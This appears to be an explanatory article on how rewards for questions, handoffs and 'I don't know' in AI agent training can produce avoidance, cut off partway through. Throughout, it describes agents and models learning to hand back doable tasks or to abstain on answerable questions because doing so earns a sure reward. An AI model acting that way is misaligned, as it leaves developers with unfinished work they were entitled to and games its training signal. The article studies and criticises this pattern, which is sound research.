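# When asking for help becomes a way to avoid hard tasks: rewards for questions and escalation in AI agents

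## Why agents are rewarded for asking

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a program's files, runs its tests and reports to a software developer. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in an online shop's payment code, where a partial refund comes out one cent too low. The agent can try to fix this by reading the refund code, changing it and running the test again. It can also look at a file or two, write "How would you like me to proceed?" and stop.

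Sometimes the agent is right to ask the developer, because the correct amount depends on a rounding rule that only she knows. At other times the agent could have fixed the test in minutes, and asking gives the work back to her. How often an agent asks in each case depends partly on the reward it got for questions during training. If asking brings more reward than the agent can expect from attempting the task, training makes it ask more often on hard and risky tasks, including ones it could have done.

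Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. An episode is one run of the job, from the developer's request to the final score. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible next move a probability, based on everything the agent has seen so far (the request, the open files, the error messages). A language model's numerical weights determine its policy. A reward is a number that a grading program gives the episode, such as 1 if the payment test passes at the end and 0 if it fails. An outcome reward depends only on whether the finished task is correct.

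Reinforcement learning uses these numbers to change the policy. The agent works through similar jobs many thousands of times, and because its choices are partly random, it attempts a fix in some episodes and asks in others. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make moves from high-scoring episodes more probable and moves from low-scoring ones less probable. If episodes that end in a question score 0.5 and episodes with an attempt average 0.3, questions become more frequent, whether or not the developers meant to encourage them on that task.

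An ask action is any move in which the agent turns to a person instead of acting. It can be a question, an escalation, or a handoff, which passes the remaining task or the decision about it to a person. The reward for an ask action is its ask credit, *a*.

### Why developers want some asking

An outcome reward on its own gives an agent little reason to ask when it could guess. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents coding and database tasks with gaps in the instructions. One task calls for a count of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". An agent that guesses a cutoff in seconds will write a query that runs and returns a plausible but probably wrong count. Most benchmarks check only the result, so a lucky guess scores the same as a correct answer the agent reached by asking. The coding agents tested on the benchmark rarely asked at the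 right time.

Anthropic trains its model Claude, for safety reasons, to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. It considers a model's ability to notice its own uncertainty and act on it a safeguard alongside permission systems and human oversight. The company also studied why its coding agent, Claude Code, stops on its own, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval for an action in 11%. These shares are approximate because Claude itself classified the reasons.

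Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly. That caution seems right, because an agent that had learned to hand off whatever looked hard would also ask more questions on harder tasks, and the figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

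### From exam grading to a training reward

The best-known argument for not penalizing models that decline to answer concerns factual question answering, not agents. There the counterpart of asking for help is abstention, usually by saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep inventing facts partly because of how tests are graded. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. If a model has no idea when someone's birthday is, a random date is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing scores about 0.003 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that always guesses when unsure therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that admits its doubt, however slim the chance of guessing right.

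Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which is relevant to coding agents because it consists of repairs to real software. A repair counts if the unit tests pass, so an agent that only asks how to proceed gets the same score as one that submits a broken fix.

Two models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates, as figures in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* show. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is two points ahead on accuracy, but if each right answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

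Kalai and colleagues propose essentially that subtraction as a remedy. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence level given in the test's instructions. At *t* = 0.75, an error loses 3 points, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE exams also deducted points for wrong answers.

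*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, adds that penalizing errors is strategically equivalent to rewarding abstention. Deducting 3 points per error creates the same incentives as deducting nothing and giving 0.75 points for "I don't know". For agents, this means that a developer who only meant to discourage mistakes has also rewarded not trying. The paper recommends stating the penalty with each question, partly because the right size varies so much. A made-up acronym, for example, does less harm than a made-up load limit for an elevator.

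Their proposal was about tests, but in the same month as the 2025 paper, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a score of this form as a reward for reinforcement learning: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* cites Kalai's group for the point that accuracy-only training favours guessing. The score follows earlier practice in evaluating factual answers, where researchers subtracted the share of errors from the share of correct answers. The training algorithm samples several responses to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If a group consists of one "I don't know" and one invented fact, a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else gives both responses −1, so the algorithm strengthens neither. The three-valued reward gives the abstention 0 and the invented fact −1, so the algorithm strengthens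 the abstention.

It worked rather well on factual questions. On the CRAG benchmark, wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with access to retrieved documents fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, while correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The two-valued reward produced more correct answers (60.3%), but 39.5% were still wrong and the model almost never abstained.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention at +0.5 instead of 0. The model then abstained on 33.7% of questions, up from 24.0%. Errors fell by 3.6 points, but correct answers fell by 6.1, as calculated from the published scores. On balance, the extra abstentions replaced more right answers than wrong ones. These models had no one to hand a task to, but the same pattern is a concern when agents are rewarded for asking for help.

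Other researchers have since adopted the reward, some with a penalty other than 1. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the +1/0/−1 version sets the same threshold, a 50% chance of being right, for every question, whereas the original proposal varied the penalty with the stakes. The payoff argument shows what a rational agent would do under such a rule, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that step-by-step training need not arrive at that policy. This paper also concerns abstention in language models.

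### What happens after the agent asks

For an agent, unlike a quiz-taker, the effect of asking depends heavily on what happens next. The agent may get an answer and continue working. Trinh and colleagues gave their agents a tool named ask_human(), with a second language model playing the human. If a question was about information missing from the task, the tool returned that information; otherwise it returned "irrelevant question". Either way, the agent still had to do the task. Similarly, Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and its competitors Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. In the payment case, the agent might ask whether refunds round up or down, read the reply, edit the code and run the test.

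Agents often can't ask such questions at the start. When Trinh and colleagues removed the tools for exploring the database and left only the task description and ask_human(), Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the gaps by asking, down from 61%.

When an agent requests approval, it already knows what it wants to do and waits for a yes before a risky step. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, that agent needs permission to run shell commands, edit files, or read files outside the folder it started in. Much of this behavior comes from the software around the model rather than the model's policy, so a training reward doesn't directly affect it. But an agent can also choose to check first, as when the payment agent has a patch ready and asks before applying it to the live shop. The developer then has a concrete proposal to accept or reject. Still, requests take attention, and people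 try to limit them. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

A terminal ask ends the episode, so the grader scores the agent without a finished task. Whether a question is a terminal ask depends on the setup as much as on the wording. If an agent asks "How would you like me to proceed?" in everyday use, the developer can reply and the work resumes. In a training environment where nobody can reply, the same question ends the episode, and the developers training the agent have to decide how to score it.

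This makes the terminal ask the easiest of these moves to misuse. After an answered question or an approval, the agent still has to get the test to pass, so a pointless question brings no reward (unless the developers reward questions themselves, which is a separate problem). After a terminal ask, the agent gets the ask credit instead of the outcome reward. That credit is certain, while an attempt may fail. The agent can also get it with a single sentence that fits almost any task, while a repair may take dozens of steps. The episode doesn't show what an attempt would have achieved, so a grader that sees only the final message can't tell a hopeless task from an easy one.

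Answering "I don't know" in a single-turn task is similar to a terminal ask, because both end the task for a fixed score. Findings about abstention therefore apply much more to terminal asks than to questions that get an answer. But unlike a single-turn "I don't know", a terminal ask can come after an hour of work and leave a person with half-edited files.

### Escape hatches, avoidance and justified handoffs

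The handoff value, *h*, is what a handoff is worth to the person after subtracting her time and effort. A terminal ask is an escape hatch if its credit exceeds *h*, because the credit then rewards the agent for avoiding tasks worth attempting.

Suppose the developer values a passing payment test at 1, a harmless failed attempt at 0, and a bare "How would you like me to proceed?" at 0.1, since she learns little from it except that the test still fails. The outcome reward scores attempts the same way, but the grader gives the question 0.5. An agent with a 40% chance of fixing the test then gets an average reward of 0.4 for trying and 0.5 for asking. Training on this reward pushes the agent towards asking, even though an attempt is worth 0.4 to the developer on average and the question only 0.1.

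The result is avoidance, which means asking or handing off a task when an attempt would have served the person better. The term describes a pattern of behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent is lazy or afraid. In the payment case, stopping would be avoidance if the missing cent came from an ordinary bug that was visible in the refund code and that the agent had a fair chance of fixing at no risk.

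A handoff is justified when the agent lacks a needed fact, permission or ability, or when the possible harm of acting outweighs the delay. The rounding rule may be in a contract with the bank that the agent cannot see. The repair may require a change to live payment settings that the agent has no authority to make, or a password it lacks for the payment provider's test server. Or the only way to check the fix may be to send real refunds to customers, which risks more harm than waiting for the developer.

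Several of the reasons Claude Code stops appear to require the user's help, most clearly missing credentials. The largest group is a choice between approaches. Some of those choices belong to the user, but the agent could have settled others by running the tests.

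## The chance of success at which asking pays better than trying

Whether an agent earns more by trying or by asking depends on its chance of success, *p*. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a finished task, deducts λ points for a failed one, and gives the ask credit *a* for a terminal ask. An attempt earns 1 with probability *p* and −λ with probability 1 − *p*, so its average reward is

*p* − λ(1 − *p*) = (1 + λ)*p* − λ.

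Trying pays better than asking when this exceeds *a*, which happens when

*p* > (*a* + λ)/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Here is how it changes with the penalty and the credit, along with the better-paid move on a task that the agent has a 60% chance of finishing:

| Penalty λ | Ask credit *a* | Break-even probability | Average reward for trying at *p* = 0.6 | Better-paid move |
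|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.6 | try |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 | try |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.2 | ask |

The middle row is the three-valued reward from *TruthRL*, with the 50% threshold that Pan and colleagues pointed out. The bottom row is the variant in which Wei's group gave +0.5 for "I don't know", which raises the threshold to 75%. On questions where its chance of success is between 50% and 75%, a model that answers is right more often than wrong, so the formula predicts that the extra abstentions will replace more right answers than wrong ones. That happened in the experiment, but this is only one comparison, and it concerns factual questions, not agents.

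If we rescale the rewards so that a failure counts as 0 and a success as 1, the break-even probability equals the credit for asking on the new scale. This is why Kalai's group could treat a penalty for errors as equivalent to a reward for abstaining.

The same calculation is much older than language models. A machine that reads printed characters can reject an unclear one instead of guessing. Chow (1957) designed such a system by assigning weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and in 1970 published what people now call Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that if the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection, the program should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. With an ask credit of 0, a failure scores 1 + λ points less than a success, and asking scores 1 point less. Dividing by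 1 + λ to make the failure penalty 1 gives *c* = 1/(1 + λ), so the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), which is the break-even formula with *a* = 0. A different credit changes only *c*, which becomes (1 − *a*)/(1 + λ).

An agent can follow Chow's rule without knowing its exact chance of success. If *c* is 0.2, it needs to know whether its chance is above 80%, but not whether it is 88% or 96%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which *c*, the penalty for rejecting, varies from case to case. Agents probably need this version, since a question disrupts a developer more when she is asleep than when she is watching the agent work.

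These incentives affect training even if nobody calculates *p*, because the average reward for attempts already depends on it. But training can leave the agent short of the threshold or push it far past.

### Where avoidance begins

The developer's own break-even probability uses the handoff value *h* in place of the ask credit. Suppose a failure is as bad for her as a success is good (λ = 1), and a handoff takes time and effort that she values at 0.3, so *h* = −0.3. She is better off with an attempt whenever *p* is above (−0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.35. If the grader gives 0 for a handoff, however, the agent earns more by trying only when *p* is above 0.50. Training therefore rewards the agent for handing off every task with a chance of success between 35% and 50%.

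Suppose a repair has a 45% chance of working. On average, the developer gets 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 if the agent tries it and −0.30 if the agent hands it off, so she would prefer that it try. The agent gets an average of −0.10 for trying and 0 for handing off, so it hands off, leaving her 0.20 worse off on average.

An ask credit of 0 is 0.3 too high here, even though it looks neutral. It may be about right for a factual question, where reading "I don't know" takes a second and the user can look elsewhere, but it is harder to defend when the agent leaves someone else to finish the repair.

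The range of avoided tasks has a width of (*a* − *h*)/(1 + λ). In the earlier example where the grader gave 0.5 for a question worth 0.1, the agent would avoid tasks with a 10% to 50% chance of success. That range is much wider than in the last example, partly because the excess reward is larger and partly because there is no penalty for failure.

Exaggerating the penalty for failure has a similar effect, even if the ask credit is exactly right. Suppose a failed repair does no harm and a handoff is worth 0 to the developer, so any chance of success justifies an attempt. If the grader deducts 1 point for each failure to discourage sloppy work, the threshold rises from 0 to 50%.

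A credit can also be too low, so lowering it as far as possible is no solution. If λ is 1 and a handoff is worth 0.4 to the developer, she wants the agent to try only when its chance of success is above 70%. With an ask credit of 0, the agent tries whenever its chance is above 50%, so it attempts tasks between 50% and 70% that it should have handed over.

### Effort that the agent stops making

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but an agent can often raise it by working harder, for example by reading another file, reproducing the bug or writing an extra test before changing the code. An ask credit can remove the incentive to do this extra work.

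Suppose the payment agent has a 30% chance of fixing the test with a quick edit. Studying the refund code first would raise the chance to 50%, but the reward deducts 0.1 for the extra computing time. With λ = 1, the average rewards are:

| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Quick edit | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |
| Study the code, then edit | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
| Ask, with a credit of 0 | 0 |

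If the agent can't ask, it studies the code, because −0.1 is better than −0.4. Once it can ask and receive a credit of 0, it asks instead. Studying the code is just as useful as before, but the agent no longer gains credit by doing it. Developers who add a way to ask may find that the agent also prepares less for tasks it used to finish half the time.

This is a loss if a handoff is worth −0.3 to the developer, because she would rather have the careful attempt, which is worth −0.1. Setting the agent's credit for a handoff at −0.3 would then restore its incentive to study the code. If she can answer with almost no effort, the agent is right to ask.

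In general, if the effort reduces the reward by *e*, trying has a higher expected reward than asking only when the chance of success after the effort exceeds (*a* + λ + *e*)/(1 + λ), which is 55% here. A penalty for computing time therefore has the same effect as raising the ask credit, if the agent can avoid the penalty by asking.

### Stopping partway through a task

An agent also learns about its chance of success as it works. A bug that looked simple may turn out to be in a library the agent can't change. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study when a language model should give up partway through a long chain of written reasoning. Their models solve maths problems without working with people, but the calculation is similar.

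In their setup, the model can produce a stop symbol after any token (a word or part of one), which ends the response and earns a fixed reward. A correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The rule is to stop as soon as the expected reward for continuing falls below the reward for stopping. Since errors carry no penalty, the expected reward for continuing is the chance that the final answer will be right (leaving aside a possible extra term that discourages the model from drifting from its original behaviour). The rule is therefore the break-even formula with λ = 0, applied at every token.

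Davidov and colleagues prove that the rule never does worse on average than always finishing, because it stops the model only when continuing is worth less than stopping. If the model can reach such a point, the rule does better. The proof assumes that the model knows its exact chance of success. In practice, the researchers trained a small network to estimate that chance from the model's internal activations.

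The stopping rule worked well on hard problems. The model Phi-3 got only 16% of the problems in OlympiadBench right when it answered all of them. When the rule made it abstain on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the alternative methods. For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 43% to 91% at the same abstention rate, while the best alternative reached 75%. But coverage, the share of tasks the model attempts and finishes, falls to 10%.

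The proofs take the reward for stopping as given. The paper describes this reward both as the usefulness of the fallback, which could be a human expert, and as a setting for controlling how often the model abstains. These can conflict, because if a developer raises the reward to save computing time, it no longer measures what a handoff is worth to the expert. An agent that follows the rule will then give up on work the expert would have wanted it to finish.

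An agent that reads files and runs tests has another reason not to stop too early, since it may learn from the next step whether the task is feasible. Suppose errors carry no penalty and the ask credit is 0.5. Before the payment agent opens the refund code, it is equally likely to face an easy bug, which it can fix 80% of the time, or a hard one, which it can fix 10% of the time. Its overall chance of success is 45%, so asking immediately earns more on average than committing to an attempt. But if it reads the code first, it can try the easy bug and ask about the hard one, for an average of (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65. Reading first is therefore better than asking immediately unless the extra step reduces the reward by more than 0.15.

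The stopping rule would miss this because it compares the value of exiting now with that of carrying on to the end, and ignores the option of stopping later. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this "option value of waiting" when they compare their rule with methods that decide at a fixed point. They also prove that their rule is the best possible, but only if the underlying model is already the best one that never abstains and there is no extra term for drift. That result covers a model whose own text is all that changes between steps, so it doesn't carry over to an agent that learns new facts from files and tests.

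Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, includes the cost of the work still to be done. In this case a small model hands over to a stronger model, not to a person. If the alternative is to finish the job alone, the small model should hand over when its chance of success is below

*q* − γ/*L* + (*T* − *t*)κ/*L*.

Here *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right, *L* the penalty for a wrong final answer, γ the penalty for handing over, and κ the penalty for each of the *T* − *t* steps left. Suppose *q* is 0.9, the penalty for handing over is a fifth of that for a wrong answer, and the penalty for each step is a hundredth. With 20 steps left, the threshold is 90%. When only the answer remains to be sent, it is 70%. The formula leaves out the steps already taken because their penalty applies whether or not the agent hands over.

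So the incentive to hand over is strongest at the start, when most of the work remains. Shaikh treats the burden of handing over as constant, but when a person takes over, it can change during the job, for example if the agent leaves half-edited files. His first test, in which a small coding model escalated to a larger one, also used a fixed threshold, so it doesn't show how well a changing threshold works in practice.

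### When a mistake cannot be undone

Some failures do so much harm that the agent should ask even when it will probably succeed. With an ask credit of 0, the break-even probability is 50% if a failure loses as much as a success gains, 90% if it loses nine times as much, and 99% if it loses 99 times as much. An agent that is 95% sure of its payment fix should try it on a test server. If it can only check the fix by sending thousands of real refunds, a 5% chance of sending the wrong amounts may be far too high.

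*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that agents face such losses more often than chatbots do. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may already have deleted a record, sent a message or completed a payment. An early mistake can also limit what the agent can correct later, so the loss includes all the mistake's consequences.

Rewarding handoffs too highly matters less on high-stakes tasks. With λ = 99, giving a reward of 0 for a handoff worth −0.3 raises the threshold only from 98.7% to 99%. With λ = 0, giving a reward of 0.3 for a handoff worth 0 would raise it from 0% to 30%. Harmful avoidance is therefore mainly a problem on low-stakes tasks, where the agent could have tried without risking much.

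Still, an agent that asks before every risky action saves little work, so researchers have studied whether it can learn to ask less without becoming dangerous. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that can ask a mentor for help at any step. The mentor shows what they would do, and the agent remembers it. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances because small risks add up. An agent with a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps.

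Their first main theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of queries falls to zero over time is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections so that advice about one doesn't help with the others. An agent that rarely asks gets no advice about most sections and has to guess. It guesses wrong a constant fraction of the time, and over a long run the small risks from those guesses accumulate until a catastrophe is almost certain.

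Another theorem shows that the agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour is regular enough to learn and if what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, which the paper calls local generalization. The agent mostly follows its best guess about what the mentor would do, but asks when its situation differs too much from those where it has seen the mentor choose that action. As the number of steps grows, both the rate of queries and the gap between the agent's safety and the mentor's go to zero.

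This can take a very long time. The theorem's bound on the share of steps with a query shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound after a million steps is 10% if one number is enough, but about 72% if it takes ten. An actual agent could need far fewer queries, since this is an upper limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a light workload for the mentor within any realistic time.

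That agent only tries to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that also has to do its job well. The paper's example is a choice between two unknown actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Trial and error is useless here because the agent can't undo the wrong choice. With a mentor, and under similar assumptions about learning, the algorithm's average reward approaches the mentor's while the rate of queries again goes to zero.

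Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. Their agent, which can defer to a mentor, keeps a set of plausible models of the world and plans for the worst case among them. At each step it also samples a plausible model of the world and of the mentor, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. They also show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the one to cause an event that has never happened before. But the performance results only hold in the limit, and the method generally takes too much computation to run.

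These agents ask because the mentor's choice is safer or more valuable than their own, and because the answer helps them manage alone later. None of them is rewarded for the act of asking. A request that ends the task and teaches the agent nothing wouldn't reduce future questions. The theory therefore supports asking in risky and unfamiliar situations, but not a fixed reward for giving up.

Asking at the right time also requires an agent to notice that its situation is unfamiliar before it acts. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in a video game where the agent should reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test. The agent asked for help when it was uncertain which action to take, and a second program, trained on the test levels, acted as the supervisor.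 Help improved the results, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. The reward included no penalty for using the supervisor's time, and the methods were compared at the same rate of questions. The agent therefore timed its questions poorly even without a reward for asking.

### How language models choose between acting and escalating

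*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured where current language models set their thresholds. In the paper's setup, an escalation costs *c*ₗ in human labour, a wrong action costs *c*_w, and a correct action costs nothing. The best threshold is then 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*_w, which is Chow's rule again. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

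The study tested eight models from four families on five datasets of recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a user would prefer, and, only as a side check, whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. After each prediction, the model chose between implementing it and escalating to a human. Nobody took over the escalated cases, so the results describe one-step choices by language models, not the behaviour of agents working with people.

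To separate caution from self-confidence, the researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, for instance that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A value above 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would escalate more than half its predictions even if they were certain to be right.

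Size and model family didn't explain the differences. GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91%, while GPT-5-mini's was 53%. By the formula, GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error was about twice as bad as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it was about eleven times as bad. Neither model was wrong, since these prompts didn't specify how bad either outcome was. The study also doesn't show whether the cautious models got credit for asking during training, because it only measured their behaviour.

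The models also misjudged their own accuracy. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was close, at 80% against an actual 78%, but for particular types of cases it was off by as much as 38 points. A model that means to act only when its chance of success is above 75%, but overestimates that chance by 10 points, will act whenever its true chance is above 65%.

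The researchers then told the models that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, and counted how often they made the choice that the 75% threshold called for:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and extra reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

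Qwen improved only when it was given both the costs and extra reasoning. With extra reasoning alone, it predicted more accurately but also escalated less, so its choices were no better overall. GPT-5-mini improved with either change and improved most with both. The runs with extra reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on written examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film dataset, which they had left out of training.

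This success depended on having the accuracy figure in the prompt. When the researchers removed it in tests on the hotel and loan data, correct choices fell to about 84%. The model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that. The exact accuracy hardly affected the decision when the penalty for an error was very low or very high. But when an error was penalized four times as heavily as an escalation, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to apply the threshold but not to estimate its own chance of success. A coding agent facing a failing payment test has no statistical rule to supply that number.

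## How training can push an agent to ask about almost everything

The break-even probability shows which move earns more reward on average, but training algorithms work from only a few attempts at a time. The way they turn those attempts into changes to the model can distort the incentives, so an agent may learn to ask about nearly everything even when the developer has set the penalty and the ask credit correctly.

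The evidence so far comes from language models that learned to say "I don't know" to factual questions. In the extreme case, a training failure called abstention collapse, the model learns to abstain on almost everything, including questions it can answer.

### How the algorithm compares attempts

The algorithm that *TruthRL* uses to compare responses to the same question is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and most of the other experiments below use it too. A group often has eight responses, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage:

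advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are, so dividing by it puts every group on the same scale, whether its rewards differ by a lot or a little.

Suppose seven of eight responses are wrong and earn −1, and one is "I don't know". Here is the abstention's advantage for three different credits:

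| Reward for abstaining | Group average | Abstention's lead over the average | Standard deviation | Abstention's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.875 | 0.875 | 0.331 | 2.65 |
| −0.9 | −0.9875 | 0.0875 | 0.0331 | 2.65 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact value in the first two rows is √7. Cutting the credit from 0 to −0.9 makes the abstention's lead ten times smaller, but it also makes the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the advantage stays the same. In a group like this, only the rank of the abstention counts. If it earns anything more than a wrong answer, training strengthens it at full force. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so a vanishingly small lead would count for less.)

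The same arithmetic applies if the payment agent submits failed repairs in seven episodes and ends the eighth by asking "How would you like me to proceed?" Training reinforces the question just as much when the credit for asking is 0.01 above the reward for failure as when it is a full point above.

The size of the credit matters again once the group also contains a right answer. With one right answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the advantages are:

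| Reward for abstaining | Right answer | Abstention | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 2.64 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| 0 | 2.33 | 0.90 | −0.54 |
| +0.5 | 2.03 | 1.38 | −0.57 |

A higher credit for abstaining also weakens the signal for the right answer, because all the responses share one average and one standard deviation. Pan and colleagues call this the coupling problem. When they varied the credit with the difficulty of the question, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with a fixed credit of 0, and a score for abstaining on the right questions rose by only 0.15. Both differences are small and come from single training runs, but the drop in accuracy is in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

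These two kinds of group can combine to train the wrong policy. Suppose abstaining earns −0.9 and the model has a 10% chance of answering correctly. An attempt earns −0.8 on average, so the model should try. But if it makes seven attempts and abstains once, there is a 48% chance that all seven attempts are wrong, in which case the abstention gets an advantage of 2.65. When at least one attempt succeeds, the abstention's advantage is negative but usually small. The average over all such groups is about +1.1, so training makes the model abstain more. For groups of eight with one abstention, training stops favoring abstention only when the chance of success reaches about 24%, even though attempting earns more on average whenever that chance is above 5%.

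### The abstention trap

How often this matters depends on how many groups contain no right answer. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of factual questions. It left out groups whose responses were all of one kind, since every advantage there is 0, and groups with no abstentions. Among the remaining groups, those with only errors and abstentions dominated.

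In those groups, abstaining gets a positive advantage whenever it is rewarded more than an error. Gao and colleagues argue that this drives the model into an "abstention trap" early in training, before it has learned more right answers. If the model then abstains in all eight responses to every question, all the advantages are 0 and it stops learning.

Wei and colleagues had sorted their groups in a similar way. Abstaining became more common during training in groups with only errors and abstentions, and less common in groups with at least one right answer. The three-valued reward can therefore increase or decrease abstaining, depending on how many training questions the model can already answer. A single right answer isn't always enough to discourage abstaining, as the middle row of the last table shows. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, an abstention gets a positive advantage whenever the group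 has more wrong answers than right ones.

Gao and colleagues compared the two-valued and three-valued rewards on Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions:

| Model and reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, +1/0/−1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
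| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right answers only | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, +1/0/−1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |

These figures don't prove that Qwen abstained too much, even though its 83% abstention rate looks like a collapse. The version of Qwen that always answered got 25.1 points more right and 57.9 points more wrong, so only about 30% of its extra answers were right. This reward needs 50% to break even. For Llama the share was about 40%. Abstaining on all of those questions was therefore better than answering them all, although some may well have been worth answering.

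Other results in the paper are harder to defend. When Gao and colleagues trained on batches of 64 questions with the three-valued reward, the model quickly came to abstain on every question. Abstention also spread to other kinds of task. After Qwen was trained on factual questions alone, its share of correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 6.0 points while its share of wrong answers fell by only 3.8, so it did worse even by the reward used to train it.

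### Changing the credit barely changes the behaviour

If the size of the credit for abstaining often makes no difference to the algorithm, changing it should be a poor way to control how often a model abstains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* by training separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B with credits of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0. A right answer always earned +1 and a wrong one −1.

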